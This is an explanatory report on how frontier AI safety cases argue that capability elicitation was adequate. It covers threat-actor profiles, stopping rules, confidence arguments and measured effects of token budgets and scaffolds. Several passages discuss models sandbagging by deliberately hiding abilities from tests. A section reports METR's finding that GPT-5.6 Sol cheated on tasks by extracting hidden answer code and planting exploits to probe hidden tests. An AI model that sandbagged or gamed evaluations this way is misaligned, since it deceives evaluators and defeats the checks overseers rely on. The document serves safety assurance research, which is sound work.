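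Developers broadly accept that elicitation should match what the relevant threat actors could do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Microsoft's policy that elicitation should reflect the resources available to those actors, and OpenAI's aim of approximating the high end of what threat actors would do. But many company policies describe the actors too vaguely for anyone to check the match. Zhang surveyed twelve developers' policies in April 2026. The coding company Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other companies used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor.

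Testers need a description of the attacker to know whether to give the model five attempts at each task or 100. Zhang proposes writing this description before testing begins, much as medical researchers register a plan of analysis before a trial. The description covers six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

Using several attributes also exposes a weakness in the template's ranking of attackers on a single scale. One of Zhang's examples is a criminal group of five with between $50,000 and $1 million and at most a week. The group has far more money than the template's technical non-expert, but less time. Tests limited to the group's budget and one week could miss what an amateur would discover in a month of tinkering.

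*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, includes a criterion on whether a company gives reasons to think its elicitation matches attackers' efforts. The policy containing the Microsoft wording scored 75% on this criterion. It lost marks because it doesn't specify attackers' assumed resources or how much computing power the company would use for fine-tuning. A reviewer would need these details to challenge C8.1.

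The template's advice to concentrate on the "easiest" threats, those that require the least sophisticated abilities, has a further problem. Goemans and colleagues reason that if a system cannot enable these, other areas are unlikely to be of high concern. But the people behind the easiest threats are also the worst at elicitation. A state could get more out of the same model, so a model's failure under novice-level elicitation is weak evidence about what it could do for a state.

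### When testers can stop

Testers also need a rule for when to stop. For state-of-the-art elicitation, Goemans and colleagues recommend several rounds of changes to the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning. Testers measure the effect of each round on a development set, which is a group of practice tasks kept separate from the final test. They stop once they see no more spurious failures, meaning failures with a cause other than lack of ability, and more work brings diminishing returns.

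Suppose the development set contains 20 programs, and the model finds flaws in two, then six, then eight as the testers improve the prompt. Two more rounds leave the score at eight, so the testers could call this diminishing returns and stop. But the score might jump to 13 if they let the model run the programs. The flat results showed only that better wording had stopped helping.

A stricter version of the rule deals with part of this problem. Goemans and colleagues write that testers should ideally not stop while they know of any approach that would predictably bring a large improvement. Under it, the testers in the example could not have stopped at eight, because letting a model run code is a well-known technique. The rule still depends on what the testers know, so a developer that relies on it also needs good evidence that its testers were well informed.

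Diminishing returns are a better reason to stop testing when the likely attacker is an amateur than when it is a government. Testers may reasonably decline to spend another $50,000 to find one more flaw, but a state attacking a power grid might spend it.

### Evidence about sandbagging

The template's main evidence for C8.2 is the same fine-tuning evidence, E8.3. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce successful solutions, so a model that was deliberately underperforming would have to resist the training. Goemans and colleagues argue that a scheming model could not resist it without a sudden and significant jump in capability, citing experiments on models trained to hide abilities. Defeater D8.3 is that such a jump might have happened.

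They suggest checking for jumps by comparing a model with the trend in its family. The comparison could use test scores or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. Pretraining loss seems the better choice, because test scores are the evidence in doubt and a sandbagging model could keep them on the trend by answering some questions wrongly.

Since E8.3 supports both C8.1 and C8.2, poor training examples would weaken both claims. A reader who counts the evidence nodes under each claim could easily overestimate how much independent support the claims have.

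In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the frontier models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. That judgement was harder to defend a year later, because METR could not confidently rule out sandbagging by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

They also considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse. This is doubtful, because a model that underperforms only when it detects a test could still help a novice at full capability, and the claim that it cannot help novices would then be false.

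### The assumption that comes back

Even strong evidence for C8.1 and C8.2 establishes C7.x only if there are no other important causes of under-elicitation. Goemans and colleagues make this condition side-claim C8.x, which they leave "as an assumption unsupported by evidence". They do the same with C5.x, the claim that they have considered every relevant aspect of the test tasks. A developer that argues for adequate elicitation instead of assuming it therefore still assumes that it has listed every important way elicitation can fail.

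They give a reason for leaving another side-claim, C2.x, without evidence. At level 2 they divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and C2.x is the claim that these two groups cover every attack that matters. They call it logically true because the two are opposites. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) would allow this under its general rule that splitting a claim into subclaims requires a side-claim unless the subclaims logically imply the original claim.

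C2.x is true by logic only if "novel" means "not conventional", but the template's glossary defines the terms more narrowly. It defines conventional attacks as those using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as those using speculative AI capabilities and currently unknown methods. An attack that researchers have published but nobody has carried out fits neither definition. The developer can easily fix this by redefining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional.

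C8.x has larger gaps. A bug could lower a score even if the testers worked hard and the model was not sandbagging. For example, partway through its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing. Goemans and colleagues ask for a second review of the results to catch errors, but they describe C7.x as ensuring that the evaluation was free from errors, and neither C8.1 nor C8.2 deals with them. A developer could also train a model to fail at dangerous tasks, which is neither careless testing nor the model's own strategy. Finally, Goemans and colleagues' definition of ordinary under-elicitation leaves out methods that nobody could have foreseen.

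A developer could try the same repair here and define ordinary under-elicitation as everything except sandbagging. C8.x would then be true by definition, but C8.1 would become much harder to support, because it would have to cover causes nobody has thought of. The template already has this problem with novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to test for attacks they cannot foresee, so their template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the system offline. A catch-all version of C8.1 would need similar arrangements.

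C8.x is a factual claim about why models score below their ability, and experience can count for or against it, so it should not be treated like C2.x. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), whose templates for autonomous systems influenced this one, often left side-claims out of their outlines to save space, but wrote that a real application would have to detail and justify them. By that standard, a template can leave C8.x unsupported, but a finished safety case cannot.

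### What the developer still gains

Moving the assumption down a level still leaves less to take on trust. Anyone who believes that there was no under-elicitation must also believe that no unlisted cause produced any, but someone can think the list of causes is complete and still suspect that the testers were careless. If C7.x is the assumption, the reader has to accept without evidence that the testers worked hard, that the model was not sandbagging and that nothing else went wrong, whereas if C8.x is the assumption, the reader has to accept only the last of these without evidence.

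This gain depends on how strong the evidence for C8.1 and C8.2 is. A developer could support one with an audit certificate and the other with a single fine-tuning run. The reader would then have to take almost as much on trust as before, and the argument would look more thorough than it was.

C8.x is easier to refute than a general statement that elicitation was adequate, because a critic only needs to name another cause of under-elicitation and show that it matters. It also changes less from one model to the next. Whether testers worked hard enough has to be judged again for each new model, but many developers could use a good list of causes and improve it together.

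A developer could gather evidence for such a list by collecting past cases in which a model later did better than its tests had suggested, and trying to assign each one to a listed cause. If 5% of such cases had some other cause, the chance that 60 randomly chosen cases would all fit the list is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A perfect record over 60 cases would therefore be encouraging, but the sample would be biased because it could include only mistakes that someone had noticed.

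The list may not have to be complete either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether the simplifications in a safety case are "true enough" for the decision at hand. In the vulnerability example, the model found three flaws and the threshold is 20, so an unlisted cause would change the conclusion only if it had hidden at least 17. If the model had found 17, a cause that hid three would be enough, so the same incomplete list could be true enough in the first case but not in the second. AISI likewise advises less confidence in an inability argument as scores approach the threshold.

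### How later work has used the template

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to the template in 2025. It expanded the branch on novel attacks instead of the one on elicitation, but it shows how specific a side-claim can be. One step has three subclaims, about detecting a new attack, revising the safety case and taking the system offline. The side-claim is that these activities follow one another without delay, which must be true for the subclaims to add up to a response within seven days. A reviewer can check for delays much more easily than for an unspecified gap in the argument.

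The same study used 50 simulated experts, all copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, to estimate how likely the template's defeaters were to hold. They rated D8.1 and D8.2 more likely than not to hold, and D8.3 unlikely. Under the method, a claim counts as unsupported while a defeater against it remains unresolved. Goemans and colleagues offer only partial answers to these three defeaters and expect a full safety case to address them further, so a developer that copied their elicitation branch unchanged would not yet have supported C7.x.

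In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat the template as an example limited to one domain and propose general types of claims, arguments and evidence that developers could combine for other systems. They also want to link safety claims to live measurements so that the case changes with the system. For elicitation, this would mean repeating the leaderboard search (E8.2) after release and reopening C8.1 whenever a better method appeared.

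A review of a different inability argument shows what outsiders look for. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they report that the case omitted side-claims, left defeaters unresolved and did not prove that the model had not been sandbagging. They also could not tell which tools and accumulated context the model might have when in use.

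The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. No current method can prove that a model is not sandbagging, so the criticism on that point sets a very high standard. Their other criticisms concern omissions that a developer could repair. The reviewers also doubt that behavioural tests can ever be enough alone when the possible harm is severe. If they are right, such a case would still need other evidence even if its elicitation subclaim were well supported.

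AISI asked organisations to try templates like this one on real systems. The 2025 study used a hypothetical system, and the case study by Lee and colleagues was about a tool for evaluating government tenders, so neither shows how well the elicitation nodes work for a frontier model that a company wants to release.

### A fragment with pass conditions

The template's elicitation nodes describe the kind of evidence a developer needs but rarely specify how much is enough. The version below applies them to the vulnerability example, with a novice who has $1,000 and four weeks. It adds a claim about technical faults, C8.3, and widens C8.2 to include underperformance that the developer caused through training. The figures are illustrative, and a developer would set its own before testing so that it could not adjust them to fit the results.

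| Node | Claim | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| C7.x | The novice could not have got the model to find 20 of the 40 flaws. | C8.1, C8.2, C8.3 and C8.x all pass. |
| C8.1 | The testers tried at least as hard as the novice could. | E8.1, E8.2 and E8.3 all pass. The last three rounds of changes, one each to the prompts, tools and scaffold, together add no more than one flaw on a development set of 20 programs. |
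| E8.1 | The records show what the testers did. | An outside reviewer confirms from the logs that the testers allowed up to $1,000 per program and used every public tool on a list agreed in advance. |
| E8.2, answering D8.1 | Nobody is known to have a much better method. | The five highest-ranked public scaffolds on the release date each add no more than two flaws on the development set. Two security firms, asked in confidence, know of nothing better. |
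| E8.3, answering D8.2 | Better training examples would not change the result. | Two teams separately write worked solutions for other programs. After fine-tuning on either set, the model still finds fewer than 20 of the 40 flaws. |
| C8.2 | The model is not underperforming through its own strategy or its training. | Testers train a copy of the model to hide a known ability, and the same fine-tuning method restores at least 90% of it. |
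| D8.3 | The model's capability has not jumped suddenly. | Its pretraining loss is within the range that the developer forecast from earlier models. |
| C8.3 | No technical fault lowered the score. | An outside reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen failed runs and finds none that failed because of a broken tool, a faulty model version or an early cut-off. |
| C8.x | No other cause of under-elicitation matters. | An outside critic with full access to the logs has two weeks to look for another cause, and finds none that adds more than two flaws on the development set. |

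If the critic finds such a cause, it becomes a new claim, C8.4, with its own pass condition. Smaller effects can remain, because the table allows one flaw under C8.1, two under E8.2 and two under C8.x. If each allowance concealed real ability and the effects added up, they would total five flaws in 20 programs, or about ten in 40 if the two sets are equally difficult. That would raise the model's score from three to 13.

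## The case for a separate confidence argument or a recorded doubt

Most of the nodes in the fragment above describe what the testers did, although the safety case is supposed to be about the model. Some safety engineers would move those nodes into a second argument about how much confidence the main one deserves, because they see elicitation adequacy as a reason to trust a test result. Others would keep a single argument, attach each known doubt to the step it applies to, and require someone to accept every doubt that remains.

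### Separating safety from confidence

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed separating the confidence argument from the safety argument in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011). They complained that people writing safety cases included anything that might bear on safety "just in case", so the arguments grew long and rambling and the writers overlooked gaps that a shorter argument would have exposed.

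Under their rule, the safety argument contains only claims about the system, its parts and their properties, and each claim must bear directly on a hazard. A test report can appear there only as evidence or context. Reasons for trusting the report go in the confidence argument because they concern the testing rather than the system. For example, software tests can mislead if the testers did not follow the procedure or tested the wrong version.

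Ordinary under-elicitation fits this scheme well, because "The testers gave the model every tool a novice could easily obtain" is a claim about the testers. Sandbagging fits less well, because "The model is not deliberately underperforming" is a claim about the system itself. In an inability argument, though, that claim serves mainly as a reason to trust the score, so a developer could reasonably keep it with the other elicitation claims. If the safety case also covers harm from deceptive models, the claim may be needed in both arguments.

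### Placing an assurance claim point

Hawkins and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. They tie each part of the confidence argument to a specific point in the safety argument, called an assurance claim point (ACP). An ACP can concern whether lower claims are enough to support a higher one, whether an item of context is appropriate, or whether evidence supports its claim.

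The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) added assurance claim points (ACPs) to Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in Version 3. A safety case author marks a link with a small black square and a label such as "ACP1". The label directs the reader to the confidence argument, which can be a paragraph of text, a goal in the same diagram or a goal in a separate module.

In the earlier drawings of the vulnerability example, the claims about the tasks and the score were both placed under one strategy. SCSC advises against putting an ACP on a single link below a strategy, because its meaning would be ambiguous. An ACP above the strategy would cover the choice of tasks as well as elicitation. The developer can avoid both problems by adding a rectangle for the claim "The model cannot find 20 of the 40 flaws", with "The model found three flaws in this test" directly beneath it, and putting ACP1 on the line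 between them. A second ACP, on the circle for the test report, could link to an argument that the report is accurate.

Hawkins and colleagues also provide a pattern for the confidence argument. The developer has to show that there is good reason to believe the step, that it has looked for gaps, and that the remaining gaps are acceptable. A gap is acceptable if evidence against the step is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the safety case does not depend much on the gap. For ACP1, the argument might look like this:

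| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| There is enough confidence that a model that found three flaws in this test cannot find 20. | The claims below |
| There is good reason to believe the step. | The logs show that the testers tried at least as hard as the novice could. After fine-tuning, the model still found fewer than 20. |
| The developer has identified the important gaps. | The testers and an outside critic separately listed ways in which the test could have understated the model's ability. |
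| The possibility of a better scaffold is acceptable. | The five highest-ranked public scaffolds each add no more than two flaws on the development set. |
| The possibility of sandbagging is acceptable. | The same fine-tuning method restored at least 90% of an ability that testers had trained a copy of the model to hide. |
| The possibility of a technical fault is acceptable. | An outside reviewer read 100 failed runs and found no broken tools, faulty model versions or early cut-offs. |

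The developer still has to gather the same evidence and only files it differently. The last three rows all rely on the first ground for accepting a gap, that evidence against the step is unlikely to exist. The second ground is harder to use here. In their insulin pump example, Hawkins and colleagues consider whether a word processor might have corrupted the design document. They can tolerate that gap partly because tests of the finished pump would reveal the error. A pure inability argument usually has no such independent check. In the AI example, only the margin between three flaws and 20 would protect the conclusion if elicitation had failed.

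### Making the step deductive

Hawkins and colleagues accept that most steps in safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the lower claims make the higher one probable without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want every step to be deductive, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower claims are. If the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the higher one, they argue, either the reasoning is fallacious or a claim is missing. The author supplies the missing claim as a side-claim, which gives each step this form:

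(side-claim and subclaims) imply the parent claim

In the example, the side-claim is that a model able to find at least 20 flaws would have done so in this test. Any uncertainty about the step is now uncertainty about the side-claim, which a reviewer can dispute directly.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger of a missing claim with a case from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Damaged planes came back with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the figures covered only planes that had survived. Abraham Wald concluded that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, and that the armour should go where the surviving planes had fewer holes. An analyst who had to write out the side-claim "Lost planes were hit in the same places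 as surviving ones" would probably have noticed the problem.

A side-claim can have its own supporting argument or be an explicit assumption, so deductive form does not settle whether a developer should argue for elicitation adequacy or assume it. Assurance 2.0 differs from both choices mainly in what it requires the developer to do about doubts.

### Handling the doubt that a better scaffold may exist

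Suppose a reviewer suspects that the model would have found many more flaws with a better scaffold, and attaches this doubt to the side-claim as a defeater. Like any unresolved defeater, it makes the side-claim and every claim above it count as unsupported.

"A better scaffold may exist" is too vague to investigate, because it is probably true of every model. The developer replaces it with a more specific claim, "A novice with $1,000 and four weeks could now obtain a scaffold that lets the model find at least 20 of the 40 flaws". The developer then runs the five highest-ranked public scaffolds on all 40 programs.

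If the model finds 22 flaws with one of them, the defeater is "sustained", and the developer has to change the argument or the system. For example, it might add safeguards and argue that they make the model safe enough.

If the best scaffold finds only six, the developer should report six instead of three, and can try to refute the defeater, for example with a second defeater: "No scaffold that a novice can obtain today gets the model to 20". The new results support this claim, though the reviewer can challenge it by naming a scaffold that the developer missed. If the second defeater holds, the first no longer counts against the argument. The developer can still keep a record of both, so that later reviewers with the same doubt can see the answer.

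These results do not cover scaffolds that someone might publish next month. The developer cannot refute the doubt this leaves, but may be able to accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the risk is below a threshold, where the risk combines the likelihood that accepting the doubt is a mistake with the worst possible consequences.

For example, the threshold might be $100,000. The developer estimates a 5% chance that someone will publish a scaffold that reaches 20 flaws within six months, and that the resulting attacks could cause $10 million of damage, so the risk is $500,000. Bloomfield and Rushby would call this doubt "significant", and the developer would have to eliminate or mitigate it. The developer might promise to test new scaffolds every week and withdraw the model within two days if one reached 20 flaws. If this cut the worst damage to $1 million,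 the risk would be $50,000 and the doubt would be "minor". Bloomfield and Rushby accept minor doubts only if their combined risk is also below the threshold, and two more doubts of this size would bring the total to $150,000, which is too high.

The 5% estimate is the weakest part of this calculation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that Assurance 2.0 requires developers to assess residual risks but does not appear to provide a method. The study examined a doubt about detecting new kinds of cyberattack and found that nobody could reliably estimate the harm from an attack of an unknown kind. The effect of future scaffolds is somewhat easier to estimate, because developers can check how much earlier ones raised scores, but a record of gradual gains would not rule out a sudden jump.

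Someone then has to take responsibility for the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, insist that judgements about acceptable risk be made consciously and recorded in the assurance case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, drew on 46 papers to produce 16 criteria for documenting defeaters. The developer would record who contributed and their expertise, why the doubt matters, what risk remains and what should prompt a reassessment. In the example, the card might state that the head of security accepted the doubt on 1 March because of the weekly tests, and that the developer must reopen it if any public scaffold finds more than ten flaws. Gohar and colleagues have applied the cards in two case studies of software-controlled physical systems, but have not yet studied how well they work for users.

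### Objections to separate arguments and residual doubts

A separate confidence argument may go unread. An executive who looks only at the main diagram will see a claim that the model found three flaws, a conclusion that it therefore cannot find 20, and a small black square between them. This is close to the short version of the inability argument, which omits elicitation.

Defenders can reply that the square shows readers where to look, and that a shorter main argument is easier to check. Hawkins and colleagues reported clearer arguments and a smaller core argument, but only from preliminary experience. Hawkins has since argued, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), that a better process would do more than new notation to stop safety cases from becoming a paperwork exercise. A company could require the person who approves a release to sign off ACP1 separately. This would be worthwhile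 for elicitation because a failure there, unlike a possible word-processor error, could overturn the whole conclusion.

Two linked arguments also take more work to maintain. SCSC warns that when documents cite one another by version number, changing one can force revisions to all the others. It suggests keeping a single index of current versions. The number of ACPs can also grow quickly. SCSC's version of the insulin pump example has nine ACPs in a diagram with only one goal, one strategy and four items of context. Hawkins and colleagues concede that covering every step of a large argument may be impractical, and would give priority to the steps that matter most for reducing risk. In an inability case, ACP1 would be a high priority.

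Keeping the confidence argument separate can also save work. If a developer uses the same scaffold to test for cyber and biological abilities, much of one confidence argument can support both safety arguments. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether several lines of argument share a weakness, and here a poor scaffold would undermine both safety arguments.

The most serious objection to recording residual doubts is that doing so can hide an unsupported assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby ignore residual doubts when they judge whether an argument is sound, on the assumption that these doubts have insignificant consequences. If someone marks a doubt "accepted" without assessing it, that assumption is unsupported.

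Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the developer must show that the risk is below the threshold. This works only if the assessor is willing to call a doubt significant, and a manager with a release date to meet may not be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that people outside the company help look for defeaters. Outsiders could also assess the residual doubts. The person who decides on the release would then accept or reject each doubt by name.

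Counting resolved doubts would not be enough. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure written as x|y, where x is the number of resolved defeaters and y is the total. A case that has resolved nine of its ten defeaters scores 9|10, even if the unresolved one is that the model may be sandbagging.

There is also little evidence that practitioners rely on Assurance 2.0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, at most two of whom named it as a method for gaining confidence.

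### Common ground with assumptions and subclaims

Developers can combine an ACP with an assumption. Core GSN does not allow support for an assumption, but Version 3 allows an ACP on the link that attaches context to an argument, and an assumption uses the same kind of link. An evaluator such as METR could therefore keep "The developer answered truthfully" as an assumption and use an ACP to explain why it is believable. A residual doubt, like an assumption, acknowledges something the developer has not shown, but it also comes with a duty to assess the risk.

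The overlap with a supported subclaim is larger. Goemans and colleagues' template already uses side-claims and defeaters, and Assurance 2.0 would also let a developer assume C8.x, the claim that no other cause of under-elicitation matters. But if a reviewer named another cause as a defeater for C8.x, the developer would have to refute the defeater, change the argument or system to address it, or find someone to accept it as a residual doubt before finishing the case.

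## How far test scores depend on prompts, tools and computing budget

Whether elicitation was adequate matters more when better elicitation could raise the score a lot. If better prompts, tools and computing budgets would have added only one or two flaws to the three found in the vulnerability example, a developer risks little by assuming that elicitation was adequate. But if they would have raised the score to the threshold of 20, the conclusion depends almost entirely on that assumption. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 include both small and large effects.

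### Larger computing budgets

Some of the largest effects come from cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports tests on some of the private tasks of AISI and the security company Irregular. AISI allowed models 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

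AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, with no natural point at which to stop. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so a novice with $1,000 could afford around 100 of them. Testers who stop at a few million tokens to save money may therefore spend less on each attempt than a poorly funded attacker would.

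A larger budget also changes estimates of how long a task a model can complete. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the strongest models' time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly two hours to 14. AISI uses an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's 50%. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in AISI's suite in May 2026 was 12 hours.

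The effect is so large because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which may be the ones that matter most to a safety case. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

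UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) used a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold to estimate how fast cyber abilities were growing. AISI explains that this setup understates what models can do but keeps the results comparable over time. Without the cap, the best models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons. The setup is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a developer who used the capped scores in an inability argument would be relying on numbers that AISI considers too low.

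Newer models also gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A budget large enough to test last year's model may be too small for its successor.

The effect varies more outside cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five other benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on its answers and five without. The table compares scores at a typical published budget with scores at the study's limit. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, scales each gain to a tenfold increase in budget.

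| Benchmark | Budget in tokens | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
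| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Larger budgets raised scores only slightly on both TerminalBench and HealthBench, but the budget rose by only 37% on TerminalBench, compared with more than 600-fold on HealthBench. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit, so a larger budget might have raised scores further. A developer who reports that "more tokens added only one point" should also report how many more tokens the model received. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain, since McFadyen and colleagues measured it on only 12 tasks and report it as 11.7 ± 11.0 points.

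Scores also depend on how the model can use its budget. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer, performance improved on all five benchmarks, including HealthBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 9.3 points when the models received no feedback and 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. These gains count the best answer in each run, so only someone who can recognise that answer would benefit. A novice attacking a program often can, because an exploit either works or fails. A test that allows one answer and gives no feedback could therefore underestimate how much the model would help that novice.

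### Scaffolds, tools and prompts

METR has found little difference between its own scaffolds and commercial ones. It mostly uses ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats, and Triframe, which generates and compares several possible actions before each step. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these scaffolds with two coding products that some readers suspected would do much better, repeatedly resampling the results to allow for chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant, and quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

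METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests run without a human. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. METR also thought that minor changes to both products, such as adding prompts not to give up early, might moderately improve their results.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found larger differences on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. Five models attempted 139 questions with three scaffolds: ReAct; one that writes a full plan before acting; and one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's best scaffold beat its worst by 14 percentage points. The gap doubled to 28 points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, which had mainly lowered the scores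 of the two more elaborate scaffolds. GPT-5.5's gap was only six points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

The gaps partly reflect ReAct's use of a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. Chance alone would also produce a small gap, since the difference between the best and worst of three scores can never be negative. All the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, which few attackers would choose.

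UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct scaffold with the best available agent on SWE-bench. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since shown signs of closing, though AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy to show the difference. ReAct was far behind the best scaffolds in late 2024, level with Claude Code in METR's test, and behind again with Opus 4.7 on GAIA. To show that a simple scaffold is good enough, a developer therefore has to compare scaffolds on its own model and tasks rather than rely on somebody else's comparison.

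Scaffolds usually supply the tools, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The British trade association techUK notes in its summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, that better access to tools through scaffolds consistently improved results in AISI's cyber tests.

The effect of prompting alone depends on the task. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers built models with deliberately hidden abilities and tried to recover them. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task. Testers could therefore try hundreds of prompts on a coding task, see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

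Researchers have found large elicitation effects before. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) refers to earlier research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

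### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol estimates

After thorough elicitation, testers still have to decide what counts as success. METR faced this decision in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also put exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

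METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. The 11.3-hour estimate is below that limit, but its confidence interval extends well above it.

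METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI's scores depend on how well OpenAI elicited and scored the model's performance, so a safety case that relied on them would need to address that too.

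Elicitation affects what a model does during a test, but its score also depends on how testers count the results. Suppose the model in the vulnerability example found three flaws by analysing the programs and copied 18 more from an answer file that the testers had left on the machine. It would score three if the testers excluded the copied flaws and 21 if they included them, and the threshold lies between those scores. The testers could not tell which score to use even from complete records of the prompts, tools and budgets.

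Neither score measures the model's ability well. Scoring it at three means counting the 18 flaws as too hard for it, although it may never have tried to find them honestly. Scoring it at 21 gives it credit for analysis it did not do. Better elicitation can help, as METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. The testers could delete the answer file, tell the model to analyse the code and repeat the test on those 18 programs. They should also keep the original transcripts, since a model that breaks into hidden files has shown some skill at exploiting software.

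A reviewer therefore needs both the elicitation method and the scoring rule, preferably with the result under each reasonable rule. Counting cheating as success raised METR's estimate by only about 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but more than twentyfold for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a safety case gave only the 11.3-hour figure and a careful account of elicitation, its readers would not know that the scoring rule was the larger source of uncertainty.

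### What a documented search should report

A search for better prompts, scaffolds and budgets can support a claim of adequate elicitation if reviewers can see how the testers carried it out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and list the settings they tried and discarded. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote this guidance mainly for automated tests other than agent tasks, but considers much of it relevant to agents.

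The list of discarded settings matters because "we tried 60 prompts" could describe 60 different approaches or one approach with small changes in wording. A record of the gain from each round shows whether scores were still improving when the search ended.

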